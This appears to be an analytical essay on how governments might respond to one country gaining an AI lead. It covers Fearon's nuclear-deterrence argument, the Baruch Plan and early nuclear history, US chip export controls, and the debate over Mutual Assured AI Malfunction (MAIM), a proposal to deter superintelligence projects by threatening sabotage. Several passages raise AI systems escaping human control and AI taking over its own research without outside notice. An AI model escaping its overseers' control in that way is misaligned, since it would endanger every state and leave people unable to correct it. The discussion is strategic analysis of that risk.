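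Fearon doubts that AI will provide either the disarming strike or the defence. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons matter because a country can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even with thousands more warheads and immense wealth, America has not been able to make North Korea give up the bomb. A country that AI made 100 times richer than its nuclear-armed rival would face the same problem.

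A disarming strike has to destroy nearly everything at once, including submarines at sea, bombers in the air, launchers on the road and weapons in deep storage. As an invented example, suppose a country has 200 deliverable weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives.

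The attacker would not know these percentages either. Fearon argues that a first strike is a single event made up of thousands of uncertain steps, and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. AI could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions nobody could have checked. Even an AI that predicted most things very well could lack a reliable estimate of whether the strike would succeed.

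A cyberattack would depend less on separate successes against each weapon, since one flaw in a command system might disable many at once. Fearon replies that a state can isolate these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than it does now. An attack on communications would also disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before it regained control of them.

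Fearon also argues that states could use countermeasures, many of which do not require the defender to have advanced AI. A state could add decoys or choose routes by tossing a coin in private, since an AI would lack the information needed to predict the result. If sensors could reveal submarines throughout the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Against a missile defence, a state could use hypersonic missiles that change course in flight, or weapons other than missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. He also points out that a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the way drug smugglers get large quantities past determined border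 guards.

Fearon allows one large exception, which is AI that lets its owner control the minds of generals or presidents. He sees no good defence against that, though he adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. He also accepts that AI could weaken today's deterrents, and that states would create new dangers by trying to restore them. For example, hiding nuclear devices in a rival's cities might restore deterrence but make a catastrophic accident much more likely.

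His argument is persuasive for countries with large, varied nuclear forces, because success against one type of weapon would not disarm them. It is less reassuring for a country that has only a few launchers or learns of a breakthrough too late to respond. It does not apply to a state without nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally would take risks on that state's behalf. Subnuclear dominance could be enough to end such a country's independence in practice. This is one reason a middle power might fear an AI monopoly more than Beijing or Washington does, even though it can do less about it.

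The first state to get extremely powerful AI could make some gains even against a nuclear-armed opponent. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the prize has the advantage. A leader in AI could therefore win territory that its opponent considered marginal, as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon also thinks that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that once several states had such AI, defenders would gain more, because attackers must expose themselves to cross ground.

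Fearon's argument makes a lasting strategic monopoly over another major nuclear power seem unlikely, even if AI research speeds up greatly. Temporary dominance below the nuclear level is more plausible, especially in cyberwarfare. That would be serious enough for other governments to resist, but it would give a nuclear power much less reason to risk a major war than a lasting monopoly would.

### What leaders believe about a rival's lead

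Governments may not accept this assessment. Mueller's point that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI also applies to nuclear strikes. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of one could attack to prevent it. Fearon expects little danger from leaders who calmly plan a first strike because AI has improved their chances. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

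*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in exercises run by RAND, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants in such games don't have to live with the results, but these participants and their more cautious colleagues all faced the same scenario, so the difference in their advice reflects what they believed about AGI.

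Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces if its rival is already nervous. He admits that Washington has limited influence over this, since companies and individuals do much more to shape opinion about AGI, and many have strong incentives to make bold claims that attract investment. Those claims may also reach officials in Beijing who have to decide how dangerous the American lead is.

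Sarah Kreps thinks that uncertainty of this kind is more dangerous than AGI itself. States can count missiles, but they cannot easily inspect the data, private code and computing clusters behind a rival's progress in AI. She compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects this uncertain period to last another 15 to 30 years, unless development speeds up. CNAS adds that AGI may arrive gradually and without visible signs, in which case governments could disagree about whether a rival already has it.

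Vaynman and Volpe draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They think a leader will be less tempted to use its advantage if it is unsure how large or durable that advantage is. Both arguments can be right, because the same doubt can make the leader cautious and alarm the follower. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the follower thinks it could lose. For example, a follower that trusted its nuclear deterrent could tolerate considerable doubt about the leader's AI.

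Kreps's remedy is to speed up development while keeping it open enough for other governments to follow. She also hopes that AGI would help by simulating how an opponent might interpret a blockade or sanctions. Brundage's chapter objects strongly to the speed, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Openness seems easier to defend, since it could reduce false alarms at any pace of development.

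It is also difficult to arrange. Kreps acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She suggests small steps that governments could carry out without intrusive inspections, such as published evaluations, hardware audits, and tracking of compute and energy use. Energy use would show roughly how much computing a rival was doing, but it would reveal much less about what the resulting models could do, which is what the rival's neighbours most want to know.

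## What governments did about the American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years, other governments had to decide whether to accept the American monopoly, negotiate an end to it or build their own bombs, and the United States had to decide how far it would go to stop them. The period is the closest historical test of how governments might respond if one country got far ahead in AI.

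### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch offered to end the monopoly by treaty. His speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect safer work such as research reactors. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives, because Baruch believed it had to lead the field to recognise cheating. Its inspectors would also have a simpler job, since any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation.

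Baruch thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own soil might need only 12 months. He therefore wanted violators punished quickly, without a veto by any of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic". According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman had refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

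The two sides disagreed most about who should give something up first. Under the American plan, the steps were:

1. States would sign the treaty and set up the Authority.
2. The Authority would take over uranium supplies and dangerous plants in every country, while the United States released its knowledge in stages.
3. Once controls and punishments were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

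The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the United States would give up its last bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build one. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the Soviet view that no negotiation could be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other states.

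Either order would have left one side exposed halfway through. If the American plan had collapsed after the second step, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs and knew more about Soviet targets. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, adds that the United States was rapidly demobilising its army and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. This was the commitment problem again, because neither side could guarantee it would keep its promise once the other had kept its own.

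The Soviet Union also objected to the voting rules. A 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records its complaint that the Authority would be a trust dominated by the United States through a guaranteed majority. The Soviet delegation had some reason to think so. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining from the vote on 30 December. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

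A fairer offer might not have succeeded either. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, who publicly condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after one of his scientists warned that the Soviet position looked weak without it. The plan's bias gave Moscow a good argument for refusing it, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

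### The Soviet crash programme

Stalin put the programme under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run his secret police, and made the physicist Igor Kurchatov its scientific head. Soviet spies had been collecting material from the American and British project for years, much of it from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos. According to a Wilson Center history of this espionage, Kurchatov wrote the requests for technical information, and only he and a few colleagues could judge what came back. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

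The stolen design saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium in a chemical plant, partly with prison labour. It finished its first bomb in August 1949. Weeks earlier, American intelligence had judged mid-1953 the most probable date.

The United States gained less from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. In June 1948, less than three years after the United States had used atomic bombs, the Soviet Union challenged it by blockading West Berlin, and kept the blockade up for nearly a year. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin aimed both to end the monopoly and to deny Washington any political gains from it.

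### Why Britain and France built their own

British scientists helped the United States build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in 1943 to share the work. Then in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which put American atomic energy under a government commission and banned sharing atomic secrets with any other country, including Britain.

In January 1947 a small committee of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, told them that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, and that other countries might well develop the weapon too. When two economic ministers had objected to the expense at an earlier meeting, an official who was there remembered Bevin replying that he did not want an American Secretary of State to talk to any future foreign secretary the way one had just talked to him. Clement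 Attlee, the Prime Minister, later explained that without a bomb Britain would have been entirely dependent on the United States, when nobody could be sure that the Americans would stay committed to Europe.

British leaders feared that their country would depend on decisions made in Washington and have little influence over them. They did not expect the Americans to attack. Britain tested its bomb in 1952, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information with it again, so the British programme restored some of the access that Britain had lost under the McMahon Act.

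France's reasons were similar, though it acted after the Soviet Union had broken the monopoly. Its governments moved towards a bomb during the 1950s, and faster after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure helped force Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. President de Gaulle told French officers in 1959 that the defence of France had to be French. He doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

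These cases suggest that an ally's objection to an AI monopoly may depend heavily on whether it has access to the technology. Britain had been willing to share a joint project, and it built its own bomb after Congress closed that project to it. Today a British ministry can buy access to an American model, so Britain has less reason to pay for its own frontier developer while it trusts that the supply will continue.

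### Why the United States did not strike first

Some Americans and Britons proposed using the monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for forcing the Soviet Union to accept international control, under threat of war if necessary. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The same year, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

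Truman rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators in a September 1950 radio address. The United States also had practical reasons not to strike. In mid-1947 it had only 13 bombs, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun Western Europe in response. It also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and its intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union was years away from a bomb. By the time the danger was plain, the Soviet Union had one. The case doesn't show whether moral restraint alone would have prevented a strike that looked easy.

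American officials considered preventive action again when China began to build a bomb. President Kennedy feared that China's ideology would make it more aggressive once it had one. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct the options that his administration and Lyndon Johnson's considered. According to a summary by the National Security Archive (2001), where both of them worked, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary attacks, and American officials discussed such action with Taiwan. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs.

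In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest. By then China and the Soviet Union had fallen out, but Moscow was not ready to help the Americans attack another communist state.

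Analysts at the State Department were less alarmed. In an October 1963 study, they judged that a bomb would be useful to China mainly for deterring attacks on its territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that they expected the United States to keep an enormous nuclear advantage, even if China built intercontinental missiles, and to face much the same border wars and insurgencies as before. They saw no need to change existing policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study well. In September 1964 Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its bomb the following month.

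The analysts had questioned whether a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much. A government worried about a rival's AI could likewise ask which military operations the system would make possible and which it would not change.

### What makes an attack more likely

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines what leads states to attack nuclear programs. It covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A list of bombings alone would leave out the attacks considered against China in the 1960s and make states look less interested in force than they were. Sarah Kreps now argues for a faster and more open AI race.

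Attacks are rare, but they are not freak events. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, count 16 between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars that were already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on an Iranian power station in the 1980s. Israel carried out the only two peacetime strikes in that period, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann's survey also describes plans that came to nothing:

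| Considered an attack | Target | When | Why it may have held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Expected military costs |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Washington would not help |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Fear of international condemnation |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Expected military costs, then a diplomatic agreement |

India came closest. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, and her government called it off at the last minute.

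A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the strongest predictors of an attack or serious plans for one. A 2020 reproduction using the original data and code obtained the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. Authoritarian states were also more likely to be attacked. Fuhrmann notes that every state without nuclear weapons that was attacked was non-democratic, although democracies such as Britain, France and India also built bombs. Leaders seem to fear that a ruler who answers to no parliament or court will use the bomb recklessly, though Fuhrmann and Kreps think such fears tend to be exaggerated. Plans that states never carried out fit this pattern less well, since Egypt considered attacking Israel and Pakistan considered attacking India, both democracies.

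Strikes also faced practical obstacles. Israel could delay the Iraqi and Syrian programmes by destroying one reactor in each country, but wartime attackers often missed their targets or did not know where to find them. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) find that the peacetime strikes caused only modest delays, and that strikes succeeded when the attacker moved long before the threat was imminent, which is also when international law supports them least. A strike can also strengthen the target's resolve. After the 1981 raid, Iraq began a secret weapons programme by a slower technical route and was close to a bomb a decade later.

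### The strikes on Iran

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. They also doubted that an attack would achieve much, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the engineers to rebuild.

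For twelve years neither Israel nor Iran openly attacked the other's territory. In 2024 they fired on each other directly for the first time, so they now had the history of violence that had been missing. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack, dropping its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain, and hitting a third complex at Isfahan with cruise missiles.

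The strikes badly damaged known buildings, but estimates of how long they delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. President Trump said they had obliterated the sites. An early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards put it at up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. Afterwards it suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where that material was.

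The strikes did not settle the conflict either. Within a year the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first four days, according to Pentagon figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026). A state that relies on strikes to hold back a rival may have to repeat them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

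Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. His main example of an American lead is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He thinks China might act before the United States uses such a lead against it. Beijing might, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling the Taiwanese factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

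The nuclear record gives some support to his view that a rival will not simply accept inferiority. But the Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by building its own bomb, without attacking the United States. Patience is easier for China today than it was for Stalin in 1946, because China already has nuclear weapons to protect it and its companies are months rather than years behind the Americans in AI. The patterns in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data are hard to apply to AI, because the states attacked in that data did not have the bomb, while the country leading in AI is a democracy with many data centres and a nuclear arsenal.

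Private development makes AI very different from the nuclear case. The American government ran the Manhattan Project and kept control of atomic energy under the McMahon Act, so its officials could decide what to offer or withhold. In AI, several companies compete within the leading country. Writing in June 2026, Ferguson suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may already have matched Mythos. If so, the leading company lost its lead to a domestic rival before any foreign government could respond. An American president who wanted to make an offer like Baruch's would need the companies' cooperation or a law to compel them.

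Civilian uses complicated nuclear control as well. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many early proposals began with the fact that atomic energy had both civilian and military uses. Baruch could still draw a rough line between a research reactor and a plant that made explosive material in dangerous quantities, but no such line separates an AI model that repairs software from one that breaks into it. Baruch's Authority would have had to manage a few mines and plants, while an equivalent for AI might have to manage much of the computing industry. A state that wanted to destroy a rival's AI capability would also have to attack data centres that ordinary businesses use.

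American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and Truman announced the end of the monopoly in September 1949. By contrast, a company could train a decisive AI system and use it privately without leaving any such trace. Everyone also knew after Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do, whereas the powers people attribute to superintelligence are still forecasts.

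The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be that AI is easier to copy. Fuchs could give Moscow a bomb design, but the Soviets needed four years and an enormous industrial effort to build a weapon from it. A thief who copies a trained model gets the finished product and can run it the same day on suitable chips. Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything, and Ferguson cites Anthropic's own estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. An AI monopoly may therefore be much shorter than the nuclear one, which weakens the case for attacking to end it. Copying also limits what an attack can achieve. The raid on Osiraq destroyed Iraq's main reactor, which Iraq could not quickly replace, but a state that bombs a data centre cannot be sure that the model isn't stored somewhere else.

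## How governments hold a rival back: chip controls and the threat of sabotage

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's AI developers by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American researchers are also debating a much harsher method, in which governments would threaten to sabotage any project that looked likely to give a rival sole control of superintelligence.

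### How the chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to get a licence before sending China any chip above a set processing power. The US government also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, such as Nvidia's best chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Separate rules cover chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands and Japan, home to some of the main equipment suppliers, introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

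In October 2022 the Bureau justified the rules by saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider aim. He said the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. Chinese officials could read that as a plan to hold back their whole economy, despite the Bureau's narrower justification.

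Nvidia soon designed a chip for Chinese customers, the H800, which stayed within the rules because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The Bureau extended the rules to cover the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales too, but agreed that summer to allow them again in return for 15% of the revenue.

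President Trump later went further and, according to CNAS, allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. By the Bureau's measure, an H200 has more than three times the processing power that required a licence in October 2022. Janet Egan and James Sanders, writing for CNAS, warn that these sales threaten a key American advantage. In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US government had still not decided whether, or how far, to restrict China's access to the best chips.

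A payment does not reduce a military danger, so the H200 policy suggests that the administration thinks the danger is modest, or that it hopes to gain more by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers clearly have less compute than American ones, but it is unclear how much of the shortage comes from the controls. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest slightly more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. On those budgets, Alibaba couldn't buy as many chips as Microsoft even if Washington lifted every restriction.

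A lack of money does not hold back every Chinese company, though. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been funding.

The gap in model quality is smaller than the gap in compute might suggest. The top American developers have perhaps 16 times as much compute, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. One explanation is that the controls mainly limit how many users China can serve and how many AI workers it can run. Another is that the controls have kept the lag from closing. The seven-month figure fits both explanations, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

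Anthropic argues that China has stayed close to the United States in AI by evading chip controls and distilling American models, and that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both. The company would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so its estimate deserves some caution. But if distillation does substitute for chips, chip controls alone will have a limited effect.

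Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, say that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to improve its chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. The Chinese government was already subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so the controls probably mainly affected private developers, who preferred Nvidia's better chips and had little reason to help Huawei until they lost access to them.

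Egan and Michelle Nie, in another CNAS article, recommend putting more weight on chipmaking equipment, because denying China the machines limits what it can produce for years, while denying it chips limits what it can acquire today. This partly answers the argument about self-reliance, because Huawei cannot replace Nvidia in China if it cannot make enough chips. Chinese toolmakers would have the same incentive to improve that Huawei has now, but they might need much longer to catch up.

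Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to track chips after a sale, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. At present, a company in Singapore, for example, could buy chips legally and send them on to China. Under the proposal, each licence would identify the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said. New firmware could also let a chip estimate its location from signal delays and stop working if it had crossed a border without permission.

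Such features would catch some smugglers, but they might also deter legal buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. If Chinese developers believed Washington could disable their chips in a crisis, Huawei's weaker ones would look more attractive.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects more broadly that trying to slow Chinese companies risks causing a conflict and has held up an international agreement on AI safety. The controls do give Beijing reason to expect to be weaker later, the expectation behind the commitment problem. But the controls work slowly, and China has responded mainly by building its own industry, much as the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

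### The case for mutual sabotage

A government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence next year would want something faster than a chip ban. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that sabotage could fill this role, and that the threat of it could keep the peace. Their argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) runs as follows:

1. A rival that builds superintelligence and controls it could dominate every other state.
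2. A rival that builds it and loses control could endanger every state, including its own allies.
3. A project on this scale is too large to hide and too fragile to protect.
4. Governments will therefore disable any project that looks like a bid for monopoly, and a government that expects this has good reason not to start one.

Hendrycks and colleagues direct much of their argument at their own country, the United States. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine this as a large desert compound that Chinese satellites could easily find, and they do not expect China to let the United States finish its work there unopposed.

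Hendrycks and colleagues describe the threatened response as an escalation ladder that starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A government would escalate only as far as it had to, and its rival could stop or negotiate at each step.

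*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes measures to keep deterrence by sabotage stable. Governments would tell each other in advance what they would do and when, and would build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. An AI system might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect the owner's secrets. Countries would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

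Oscar Delaney of IAPS points out that MAIM is both a forecast that governments will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. He thinks the forecast is more likely wrong than right. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would set American AI back by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would give way rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give the forecast about a 25% chance of being right. Raising each guess by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

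### Whether a rival would feel threatened enough

Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to cancel out a nuclear deterrent, which is another reason for doubt, since a country with a secure deterrent could survive coming second.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could suddenly grow if one country handed its AI research entirely to AI systems, which they call an intelligence recursion. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. They note that most frontier developers are planning for something like this, and argue that governments cannot base their security on hoping the developers are wrong. That is a good reason to prepare for a recursion, though a company's expectations of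 its own products are weak evidence that one would succeed.

Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *Refining MAIM*, also question whether governments have the foresight to act so aggressively. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to the danger as American ones.

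The evidence about Beijing does not support this so far. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND says most reports agree that Chinese experts see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching and care about applying AI widely as much as about having the best model. Jacob Stokes of CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Delaney's 70% depends on China's view changing as AI improves.

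A rival could lose control of its AI even if nobody plans to dominate anyone, and a nuclear arsenal offers no protection against that danger. This makes it a stronger argument for MAIM than the fear of domination. But a government that takes the danger seriously also has a reason to stop its own project.

### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but superintelligence may arrive through many small improvements. Delaney describes how the United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, without giving China a clear reason to act. Mazarr adds that progress will probably be uneven. A country might be far ahead in software but barely ahead in biology, so on that view no single moment would justify an attack.

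Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the line. Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if the recursion turned out to be faster.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "destructive enough", and no rival has tested them. Delaney similarly says that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that vagueness can help, because an opponent facing an explicit line knows how close it can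 safely come.

In these examples, the defender sees the power grid fail or the jet cross the border, but a company could let its AI systems take over more and more of its research without anyone outside noticing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects to MAIM for this reason, and warns that a sudden jump in AI ability could surprise governments.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, expect the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would be almost paranoid about the other, and either could strike because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say that the race to superintelligence itself causes this poor visibility, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and regular talks.

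Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would be tempted to attack even without MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also announce that they are ready to attack and leave their own data centres exposed. Both steps could make a false alarm more dangerous if inspections never came. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting inspections. That is possible, but the most dangerous period would come before the inspections began.

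### Whether sabotage would work

The largest new AI sites are easy to find. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, lists planned campuses including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. A proposed site in Utah would cover 40,000 acres and have its own gas pipeline. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large data centre would take three to five times as long to build underground, and that doing so would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

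Seeing a site from above doesn't tell an attacker what happens there, and, as Mazarr argues, both countries have too many AI sites to destroy without nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that developers might spread a training run over many smaller sites. For now, though, he thinks compute is centralised enough to make sabotage fairly easy. He also thinks the time and money the leader spent on protection might let its rival catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point and add that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

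MAIM also depends on the leading developers remaining vulnerable to spying. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might advise a country against the highest level of computer security, so that its rivals could see its work and would be less likely to bomb it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong security to keep trained models away from terrorists, and it would be difficult to protect a laboratory from criminals while leaving it open to Chinese intelligence.

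Even effective sabotage might not deter a government from pursuing superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a government that stops its project to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a government that has a 20% chance of finishing before its rivals intervene. If it gets nothing if it stops and nothing if its rivals sabotage the project, trying is worth 2 on average. To deter it, an attack would have to do damage worth more than 2.5 beyond the loss of the project.

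Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would cover only the riskiest work, so a government that gave up its recursion could keep its ordinary AI industry. If that industry is worth 3 and an attack would destroy it too, stopping is worth 3 and trying is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2. But if the attack would destroy only the recursion, the government would keep the industry even if it were attacked, and trying would be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. A limited attack therefore deters less in this example, but a broad one is more likely to start a war.

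Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence has to be perfect. A government that kept racing despite the threat of sabotage would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it refused every demand for talks or inspections, other governments would also learn that it was hostile. This argument seems correct, but delay and better information are much less than the stalemate that Hendrycks and colleagues first described.

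### Escalation between nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons protect a country from domination and its data centres from open attack. Delaney lists fear of escalation as a reason for China to hold back, because American AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and armed forces that Washington might see an attack on it as the start of a wider war.

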